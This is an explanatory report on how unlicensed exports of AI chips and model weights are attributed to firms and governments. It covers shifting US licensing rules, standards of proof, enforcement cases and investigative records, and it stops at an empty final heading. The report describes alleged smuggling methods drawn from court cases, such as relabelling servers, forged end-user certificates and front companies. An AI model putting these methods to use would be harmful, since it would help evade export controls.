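# Attributing Unlicensed Transfers of AI Chips and Model Weights to Firms and Governments

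## Which transfers of AI technology need a licence

Attribution, in export control, is a reasoned judgement about which person, firm or government carried out, ordered or benefited from a forbidden transfer. Where artificial intelligence (AI) is concerned, the things transferred are the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the trained models themselves, and the knowledge that goes into both. The United States has restricted sales of the strongest AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have moved them there all the same, in quantities that nobody knows well. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. (An H100-equivalent expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s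 with the same computing power.)

The AI chips covered here are accelerators, which carry out thousands of simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations are most of the work of an AI model. An ordinary processor instead runs a few long sequences of varied instructions. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading supplier of accelerators. The Nvidia generations that matter most in smuggling cases are Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and the later Blackwell, which includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. Server makers commonly put eight chips in a machine, and data centres link thousands of these machines together.

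An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular country, buyer or use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences and writes the rules on who must ask for one. Many sales need no licence, so a transfer counts as unlicensed here only if it lacked one that the law required at the time. Diversion means sending goods sold for one destination or user to another that the rules do not allow. Diverters often hide the end user, whoever finally holds or uses the item, behind a front company that buys in its own name.

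News reports often conflate four acts: a broker ships chips into China; a Chinese company rents time on chips that stay in another country; an intruder or employee steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model; or a developer trains its own model on the answers of somebody else's, which is called distillation. Exporters have needed licences for the shipments since 2022. Renting on a large scale came clearly under the licensing rules only on 19 November 2026, and weights and distillation are almost entirely outside those rules.

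### Which chips, and for whom

BIS controls chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold has been 4,800 since late 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls under the strictest tier if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, reaches 5.92. BIS added the density test so that buyers could not combine many small chips to match a restricted one. Its controls have also covered computers that contain restricted chips since the first rule of October 2022, as BIS recounted in *Implementation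 of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Whether a controlled server needs a licence then depends on where it goes and who will have it. In October 2023 BIS extended the requirement from China to 43 countries, many of them possible transit points for onward shipment, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Malaysia and Singapore were not on the list.

In mid-2025, a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy a server with eight H100s without any licence. If the buyer was the Malaysian subsidiary of a company headquartered in China, the seller needed a licence. If the Malaysian owner later resold the server to Shenzhen, that "re-export" also needed a licence, and BIS reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. Some exporters doubted whether the headquarters test applied, because BIS had restated it in the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that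 it then declined to enforce. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the requirement had applied continuously since 17 November 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named parties to whom exports need a special licence.

Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to carry a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore previously did not generally need a licence, so an investigator looking at a 2025 shipment to Johor has to find that the chips were shipped onward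 or that the buyer had a Chinese parent. The same shipment in December 2026, to a buyer with no US headquarters or parent, would be a violation as soon as it left without a licence.

It also matters who in the supply chain broke the rule. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a reseller takes over unless they had "knowledge" of the planned diversion. Warning signs in a deal create a duty to ask questions, and a seller who avoids the answers can still be treated as having knowledge. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, although prosecuting them may require extradition. Epoch AI notes that China does not forbid the trade, so a dealer in Shenzhen who resells a smuggled server breaks no local law.

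### The rule in force on the day

Thresholds, countries and exceptions have changed so often that a claim about an unlicensed transfer is empty without a date.

| Date | Change | Position for an exporter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS creates control classifications for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them | Licence needed for China |
| October 2023, mostly in force 17 November | BIS revises the performance thresholds and widens the list of countries | Licence needed for 43 countries, and anywhere for firms headquartered in China |
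| April 2025 | BIS adds the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market | Licence needed for H20 sales to China |
| July 2025 | Washington reverses course on the H20; Beijing then restricts its import | H20 sales possible again on the US side |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | No change yet in the regulations |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS replaces presumed denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equals | Licence still needed, but obtainable |
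| 19 November 2026 | BIS adds five countries and large-scale remote access, and deletes the control on model weights | Licence needed for far more data centres outside China |

A few weeks can decide whether an H20 shipment to China needed a licence. Nvidia designed the chip to stay within the earlier limits, and by Epoch AI's figures Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth before the April 2025 restriction. An H20 in a Chinese data centre is therefore weak evidence of an unlicensed transfer until somebody establishes when it arrived. The licence requirement seems to have survived the July 2025 reversal, because Nvidia announced only that the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

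Trump announced the new H200 policy in December 2025, but exporters could rely on it only from 15 January 2026, when BIS published its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Case-by-case review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer, that shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. The policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports from third countries and for Chinese-owned firms elsewhere, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary would probably be refused H200s that its parent in Shanghai could receive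 from California.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, including H200s, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. It also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips had already reached China, and only Beijing's permission was still needed.

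The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the Trump administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China. The B200, a Blackwell chip equivalent to about two and a half H100s, is also far above the ceiling for case-by-case review. A Blackwell chip found in China therefore points to a breach somewhere along its route, while an H200 found there in 2026 does not. The chip's presence doesn't show who committed the breach.

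### Renting chips that stay abroad

Remote access means renting computing time on chips that stay in another country, by sending in data and code and getting results back. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that the export regulations did not cover providers of this service, because they ship nothing to the user. Chinese companies rented capacity in Southeast Asia on that basis. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions checks.

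In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, BIS says the 2023 control on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to such an entity. On its reading, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the exporter also needed a licence if a Chinese firm was the indirect purchaser or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had read the control more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

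BIS can make a case for its new reading, which concerns the delivery of chips bought to serve one Chinese cloud customer. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) had already described the 2023 requirement as covering transactions "on behalf of" companies headquartered in the countries concerned. Its old advice on cloud services does not flatly contradict the new reading either, since that advice concerned the provider's service, not the delivery of chips. But BIS had pressed Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently, in WilmerHale's view, because it thought it needed new powers. Avellar and Grunewald, writing about enforcement in 2026, also still treated cloud access as something BIS might one day regulate. Until a court decides, a report that a Chinese firm rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia in 2025 describes conduct that most lawyers then thought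 lawful. At most it suggests a violation by whoever supplied the chips, and only if the Chinese firm was the hidden purchaser or the main user.

From 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sites that pool their capacity over a network count as one. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips are installed must itself obtain authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only rank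 or recommend products and content are exempt.

### Stolen weights and the control that never took hold

Training an AI model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good. In January 2025, BIS reasoned that the weights were the part worth guarding, because rivals can often look up or reverse-engineer the rest of a model with less effort than it takes to train new weights. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore created classification 4E091, which Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) calls the first export control ever placed on model weights.

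The control covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. King & Spalding add that it also applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology. It left out published weights, weaker closed models, and exports by American and allied firms, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

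The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations because BIS had published no formal notice of withdrawal, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out. For eighteen months, a company that sent controlled weights abroad without a licence would have broken a written rule that officials had orders not to enforce. The November 2026 rule removed 4E091, and in it BIS stated that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

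As of late 2026, no entry on the US control list names model weights. Stealing them is still a crime under trade secret and computer intrusion laws. An accusation that a company "violated export controls" by obtaining stolen weights is wrong about the law, even if its facts are right.

### Distillation and know-how

In distillation, the copier sends the original model many questions and trains a second model to imitate its answers, so the weights never leave their owner. A model's ordinary answers are not a controlled item, so the copier needs no export licence to collect them. The copier usually breaks the provider's terms of use, and possibly other laws if it used fraudulent accounts. Tracing such campaigns to an organisation requires a separate kind of investigation. Licensing applies only to the hardware. If the copier trained the second model on smuggled chips, the offence is the movement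 of the chips.

Know-how is the knowledge needed to develop, make or use a thing, whether it is in a drawing, a file or an engineer's head. Export law calls it "technology" and controls some of it, including technology associated with advanced chips. Under US regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence and may need a licence, even if the release is only a conversation or a look at a screen. Published information falls outside the regulations, and BIS has exempted deemed exports from some of its chip controls, so whether a disclosure needed a licence depends on its date and on the exact classification of the technology.

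## What has to be shown, and how firmly

An accusation that a company or government is behind an unlicensed transfer contains six separate claims, and each needs evidence of its own:

1. A controlled item moved, or somebody used it.
2. It was in a place, or with a user, that the rules did not allow.
3. No licence or exception covered it on that date.
4. The accused person or firm handled it, by buying, selling, shipping, financing or using it.
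5. That person or firm knew what was happening.
6. A government directed the transfer, or the people behind it meant a government to benefit.

Investigators usually find it easier to prove what happened to the goods than what people knew or intended. A server has a serial number and a physical location, but investigators have to infer knowledge and intent from messages, payments and behaviour, which often have an innocent explanation too.

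### One invented shipment

Suppose that in August 2025 a server builder in Texas sells 64 servers, each with eight B200 chips, to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. In December a technician posts a photograph of one of the servers in a data centre in Hangzhou, and the serial number on its label matches the builder's sales records. The data centre belongs to a Chinese cloud company in which a provincial investment fund holds an 8% stake. A news site runs the headline "Beijing smuggles 512 banned Nvidia chips".

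The photograph and the sales records are strong evidence that a controlled server left Malaysia and reached China. It is nearly as certain that the transfer had no licence, because the US government never approved sales of Blackwell chips to China. But the photograph shows only eight chips, and the other 504 may still be in Malaysia.

The evidence for the rest of the headline is much weaker. The reseller bought the server but may have sold it to a second dealer who lied about where it was going. The cloud company has the server in its building but may only be renting floor space to the server's owner. If the cloud company did buy the server, the dealer may have told it that the server was licensed. The claim about Beijing rests on a provincial fund's 8% stake, which would look the same whether the central government had ordered the purchase or had never heard of it.

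Some made-up probabilities show how confidence falls as claims are added. Suppose the investigator is 95% sure of each of the three claims about the goods, 70% sure that the cloud company bought the server, 60% sure that a buyer in its position would have known about the missing licence, and 20% sure that a company which did know was acting for a government. Each figure assumes that the claims before it are true, so the figures can be multiplied. The chance that an unlicensed server is in China is about 86%, and the chance that all six claims hold is about 7%. The chance that a government was involved is slightly higher than 7%, because it could have used a company that didn't know about the missing licence. The news site published the conclusion that requires all six claims, but its evidence supported only the three about the goods.

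### Other explanations to test

Six innocent or partly innocent explanations are common enough that an investigator should test each one before naming anybody. A licence, an early purchase or a rental abroad can mean that nobody broke the rules. If a reseller acted alone or someone made an honest mistake, the rules were still broken, but who is to blame, or how much, changes.

- The sale had a licence. This is a serious possibility for any H200 that reached China in 2026. BIS does not routinely publish licences, so the quickest test is often to ask the exporter.
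- The buyer already had the chips when the rule changed. Delivery dates settle this, and a photograph of a server rarely shows one.
- The user rented the chips abroad. A Chinese developer that mentions H100s in a technical paper may have used them in Malaysia, which before November 2026 most lawyers thought lawful.
- A reseller or an employee acted alone. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to route the company's servers to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not name Supermicro itself in the case, as Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, points out.
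- Somebody made a mistake. The early settlements of 2026 punished flawed readings of the law as well as evasion, according to Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*. A company that misreads a rule has broken it, but "smuggler" is the wrong word for that company.
- Somebody forged the evidence. In another case that Gerut describes, prosecutors allege that would-be smugglers faked end-user certificates naming buyers in Thailand. Anyone who trusted such a certificate would have looked for the culprit in the wrong country.

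### Crimes

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, breaking export rules is a crime only if the person does so "willfully". The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Courts generally take "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Prosecutors must prove this, like every other element of the crime, beyond a reasonable doubt.

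Prosecutors do not have to prove that anything left the country, because the law also covers attempts and conspiracies. The case with the alleged Thai buyers depends on this. In March 2026 the authorities arrested Stanley Yi Zheng, and Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English surrendered. Prosecutors accuse the three of ordering 750 servers for $170 million, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for export to China. One company's compliance checks stopped that order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed.

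The evidence of knowledge is unusually direct. According to court records that Gerut quotes, Kelly sent Zheng a draft pitch to potential partners, and Zheng replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." If the messages are genuine, they are strong evidence that both men knew the plan was illegal, but not evidence that any chips reached China. When Gerut wrote in May 2026, the government had until June to decide on formal charges. English's lawyer declined to comment, Kelly did not respond, and Gerut could not reach Zheng.

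An export prosecution does not require proof that a foreign government was involved either. A court could convict everyone in the invented Hangzhou case without hearing a word about Beijing. (The economic espionage statute, which covers stolen trade secrets, does require an intended benefit to a foreign government.)

### Civil penalties and "knowledge"

BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent, because the civil penalty provision doesn't include the word "willfully". The statute caps the penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the fixed sum is now about $374,000, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. BIS can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting. It must first offer a hearing on the record, where it usually has to show that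 the violation more likely than not took place. Large cases tend to settle, so often no judge tests the evidence.

Some violations depend on knowledge. It is unlawful to buy, store, sell, finance or forward an item "with knowledge" that someone has broken the export rules in connection with that item or is about to. This rule covers freight agents and financiers who never signed an export form.

BIS defines knowledge more broadly than everyday speech does, to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will exist. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of them. It has never said what percentage counts as "high". In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), it proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not", but the current definition keeps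 the old wording, so presumably an even chance is not enough.

The "high probability" in this definition describes what the exporter was aware of, and it is easy to confuse with the standard of proof. In a civil case, BIS has to show it is more likely than not that the exporter was aware of a high probability that the goods were going to a forbidden user. A reporter who concludes in hindsight that diversion was highly probable has not shown that the exporter saw the same facts or drew the same conclusion.

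Until recently BIS made little use of the broad definition. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025) describes a December 2024 Senate report that criticised the agency for never imposing significant penalties on companies that knew of a high probability of a breach. Two weeks after that article appeared, BIS and the Justice Department announced a combined resolution of about $140 million with Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips. According to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), the BIS part was based on what the company had "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability of a breach. Cadence pleaded guilty in the criminal part and admitted that employees had transferred chip design technology to a Chinese university. The guilty plea is therefore much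 better evidence than the BIS settlement of what people at Cadence knew.

### How many cases get that far

In its *Annual Report to Congress* for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, BIS reported that 65 people and companies were convicted after its investigations, with criminal fines of about $84 million and prison sentences of 2,668 months in total. It also completed 53 administrative actions, with about $108 million in civil penalties. BIS also reported that from calendar year 2024 to 2025, total civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million to about $324 million, and indictments rose from 112 to 162.

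A few large cases account for most of the money. Cadence's $95 million civil penalty was nearly nine tenths of the $108 million civil total. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, settled for $252 million, more than twice the previous year's civil total. That was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions. Most settlements are below the maximum, often far below, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. In July Bosch settled for about $36 million over sensor products and software that two subsidiaries exported to Huawei. Ford, a trade consultant, presents the Bosch case as one in which good intentions did not make up for weak compliance.

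These totals are a poor guide to AI chip smuggling. The 65 convictions include cases about firearms sent to Mexico, a heroin and fentanyl conspiracy, and false export papers for stolen vehicles. Cadence and Applied Materials exported tools for designing and making chips, not AI chips themselves. The main AI chip case in the annual report is the one against Liaw and two other defendants, which had not gone to trial. BIS calls it "the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever", but an indictment is only an accusation.

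### Government lists

Officials can also put a company on a list, which takes much less evidence than a penalty. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) gives the test for the Entity List as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". Officials need only believe that the company poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, not that it broke a rule. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, generally decides. A listed company may ask in writing for removal.

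BIS can list an address without a company name, for instance when it does not know who is operating there. In such a case, officials have judged that goods sent there are likely to be diverted but have not said who is responsible.

An Entity List entry is evidence that several departments had reasons for suspicion, though those reasons may have nothing to do with chips. If a listed company is found to have bought a smuggled server, the listing matters mainly because it tightens the licence requirement. It doesn't show that the company arranged the smuggling.

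The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" has even less to do with any particular shipment. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Secretary of Defense to publish it every year. Listed companies cannot win contracts from the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and lose access to some Energy Department funding. A company can be listed without having shipped anything illegally, for example if it contributes to the Chinese defence industry and knowingly receives help from state science programmes linked to military planning. Since December 2024, certain honours from the Chinese government can also count.

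### When courts looked at the evidence

Several companies have sued over the Pentagon's listings, and the results show how little evidence an official finding can be based on and how far courts will accept that.

In January 2021 the Pentagon put the smartphone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of the list, created under a 1999 law. The listing brought a ban on American investment. Xiaomi sued, saying that it did not fit the definition and that the Pentagon had not explained its decision. The Pentagon then produced a two-page document, according to Thompson Hine's *Company Designated as a Communist Chinese Military Company Obtains Court Injunction* (2021). According to the Cato Institute, the main facts it cited were that a Chinese ministry had honoured Xiaomi's chief executive as an outstanding "builder of socialism" and that Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G networks and AI, which the Pentagon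 regards as critical to modern warfare.

On 12 March 2021, in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the effects of the Pentagon's listing of Xiaomi. He found that the company was likely to win because the Pentagon lacked "substantial evidence". This was a preliminary injunction, so it did not finally decide the facts. In May he granted a similar injunction to another Chinese company in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021).

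The Pentagon listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, as a Chinese military company in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. That summer the Financial Times reported that government lawyers had concluded they could not win, according to WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. In October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with more grounds and evidence. Judge Paul Friedman upheld the new listing in July 2025. He accepted evidence that such sensors have military uses, and he held that a company could count as a "military-civil fusion contributor" just by being located in one of certain Chinese industrial zones. Hesai objected that Amazon's cloud business and Volvo would also qualify on this reading, as Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports. Friedman answered that the statute was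 plain, but he agreed that the Pentagon must also find a "meaningful connection to the Chinese military".

The drone maker DJI lost in the same court in September 2025. Both companies appealed, and in August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed both judgments, at least in part.

In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit explained that the Pentagon needs only substantial evidence, meaning whatever "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate", a threshold the court called "not high". The Pentagon had relied on a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that such centres receive subsidies and tax breaks. DJI's lawyers said the company had never received any help through this recognition. The judges thought it reasonable to infer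 from the article that it had, and gave no weight to a denial that came only from counsel.

DJI won on a different point. The Pentagon had also found that DJI contributes to the Chinese defence industry, but had blacked out its entire explanation. The lower court had not read the secret version and had pieced together a justification from other parts of the file and the government's arguments. The appeals court ruled that judges may uphold an agency's finding only on the agency's own reasons, and sent that question back. Caixin's *U.S. Appeals Court Orders Review of Pentagon's DJI Designation* (2026) fairly calls this a procedural victory.

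Four days later Hesai won *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) because the Pentagon had given it no chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence before listing it again. The judges did not decide whether the evidence was good enough, and they left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrects its procedure. DJI had also complained about lack of notice, but lost. Hesai's lawyers argued that a listing automatically shuts a company out of some government contracts, which is enough to trigger a right to be heard. DJI's lawyers argued only that the stigma had largely shut it out of its industry, which was hard to maintain because DJI leads the drone market.

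The outcomes depended less on how closely each company was tied to the Chinese military than on what the law required and how the Pentagon had handled each listing. Xiaomi was listed under the older law, which required that Chinese state or military bodies own, control or be affiliated with the company, and an award to its chief executive fell far short of showing that. The later law has wider categories, so a subsidised technology centre or an address in an industrial zone can count heavily towards a listing. The Pentagon also cited more sources in the later cases. The August rulings cleared neither company, and the Pentagon had named both again in its June 2026 list.

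DJI's case shows why such a list may not be independent confirmation. The public part of the finding rested on a press report and the rest on reasons that outsiders cannot read, so a journalist who quotes the Pentagon's conclusion may only be repeating another journalist's reporting.

### What a newspaper has to show

No statute sets how sure a newspaper or think tank must be before it publishes, though it may have to defend itself later in a libel suit. Each sets its own standard, and few state it as openly as intelligence agencies, which attach levels of confidence to their judgements. Readers therefore have to work out from the wording which claims the publisher is making. Epoch AI's estimate of how much smuggled computing power has reached China, for example, is a claim about goods and where they went, so it can be right even if nobody identifies a smuggler.

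The news site in the invented case could have met a high standard with a narrower headline: "Nvidia server sold to Malaysian reseller is in Hangzhou data centre". To name the cloud company as the buyer, it would have needed an invoice or proof of payment. To say the company had smuggled the server, it would have needed messages or warnings that had reached the company's staff. To attribute the transfer to Beijing, it would have needed evidence of an order, a contract or a state customer. An 8% shareholding would not have been enough.

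## Following orders, payments and shipping papers

Most smuggled servers begin as ordinary sales. A buyer places an order, signs a form about where the machines will run, pays, and books freight, and each step leaves a record. Investigators follow these records in the order the goods moved, looking for places where two of them disagree. The earliest records are the easiest to get because American agents can subpoena the seller. Once the goods leave the first foreign airport, investigators need help from another government or a participant who wrote down what happened.

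### The order and the end-user statement

The seller keeps the purchase order, which gives the model, quantity, price, buyer and delivery address. For controlled chips, the seller often has an end-user statement too, in which the buyer certifies who will use the goods and where, and promises not to pass them on to a forbidden destination. These papers link particular machines to a named buyer. If the seller also recorded serial numbers, an investigator who finds a machine years later can trace it back to its first sale.

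Anyone can sign a false statement in someone else's name, though. Prosecutors say that Tommy Shad English claimed to act for a company in Thailand when he ordered the 750 servers in October 2023, and that he signed a certification for them (The Washington Times, 2026). An investigator with only the seller's file would have recorded the Thai company as the end user. A sensible check is to contact the named user through an address or telephone number that doesn't come from the form.

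A false statement is still useful evidence because somebody signed it. Prosecutors who cannot trace the goods beyond Bangkok may still be able to prove that a buyer lied to an American seller about their destination.

### Who is behind the buyer

Company registers give a firm's formation date and address, usually its directors, and sometimes its owners. A search costs little, and the first warning is often that a firm's business has nothing to do with what it is buying. The U.S. Department of Justice announced conspiracy charges against four people over Nvidia chips for China in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that the buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal.

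A name that appears at two firms can also show that two apparently separate customers are connected. In November 2026 Singapore brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Prosecutors say the two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. They would have looked like separate customers in Aperia's sales ledger. The charge is that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to crimes by Aperia. It does not establish where the servers are now.

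Company registers mislead in two common ways. The director may be a nominee who lends a name for a fee, and a shared address may belong to an agent that sets up companies for thousands of unrelated clients. Ownership records also don't show whether any goods moved. Malaysia's trade ministry has been examining Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore company Megaspeed, but after months of work it still could not tell whether Speedmatrix had sent any of its imported AI hardware out of the country.

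### Freight records

Forwarders, airlines and customs services hold the freight records. The packing list itemises the contents of the boxes, the waybill gives the sender, recipient and route, and the customs declaration gives the classification and value that the exporter claimed. Investigators compare these documents with the order and with each other. Weight is a good test because a mismatch is hard to explain. A server with eight H100s weighs more than 100 kilograms, so a pallet of boxes that heavy is worth inspecting if they are declared as network cables.

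Accurate shipping papers may cover only one leg of a journey. A waybill from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur can be correct even if the goods go on to China a week later under a different sender and description. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export, transship or move advanced American AI chips through the country. If customs finds no permit, it could mean that the chips never left or that someone took them out illegally. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left, but according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026), his trade ministry was still trying to establish whether any chips brought into the country had left lawfully.

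The shipping papers for the first leg can also be false. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston investigation, prosecutors say that Alan Hao Hsu and others misdescribed both the goods and their recipients on shipping papers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors also allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN". A customs officer searching the declarations for Nvidia products would have missed these shipments.

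Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling by the time the Justice Department announced the operation in December 2025. Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen living in Brooklyn, and Benlin Yuan, a Canadian chief executive, were under arrest but had only been accused. Hsu's plea is strong evidence about Hsu, but it proves nothing against Gong and Yuan, who can dispute every fact in it. On 1 December 2026 EconoTimes still described the relabelling as an allegation. The government also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, so investigators have goods to inspect, which they lack in most smuggling cases.

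### Payments and messages

A bank transfer record lists the sender, the recipient, any intermediary banks, the amount and the date, and sometimes includes an invoice number in the reference field. If that number matches a purchase order, investigators can link the payment to the goods. Without an invoice number, they match amounts and dates, which works well when the amount is large and unusual but poorly when a trader has dozens of similar invoices a month.

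The payer is often more informative than the consignee, because a freight company that receives servers without paying for them is probably not the customer. In Gatekeeper, prosecutors allege that Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. In a Los Angeles case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) accused two Chinese nationals of sending chips to China through Malaysia. Prosecutors said the exporter's payments came from firms in Hong Kong and China, not from the companies supposedly receiving the goods.

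The origin of a payment does not by itself prove the destination or the customer. A Shanghai investor may legally own the debt of a data centre in Johor, and a Malaysian payer may be passing on somebody else's funds. To trace the money to its source, investigators need records from a foreign bank, which usually arrive slowly through treaty requests or not at all.

Messages are the best evidence of what people knew, and often the only evidence. To get them from phones and mail servers, agents need a warrant or a participant who hands them over. Messages can mislead because someone else may have been using the account, a translation may have made a vague phrase sound definite, and prosecutors choose which lines to quote.

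### Resale in China

Evidence at the far end of the trade comes from dealers' advertisements, invoices, and the equipment purchase notices that Chinese public bodies publish. Some of this is public because Chinese law does not forbid the trade. In January 2024, Reuters reported finding tender documents that showed Chinese military bodies, state-run AI institutes and universities buying small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. Neither Nvidia nor its approved retailers were among the suppliers, and Reuters could not establish where the suppliers got the chips.

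Such documents name a final user, which the American papers almost never do. But a tender records what a buyer asked for. The supplier may have delivered something else, nothing, or stock imported before the October 2022 controls. Dealers also advertise servers they don't have but hope to find once a customer pays. These documents usually lack a serial number, and without one nobody can connect the Chinese sale to the American one.

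### The Earthmade indictment

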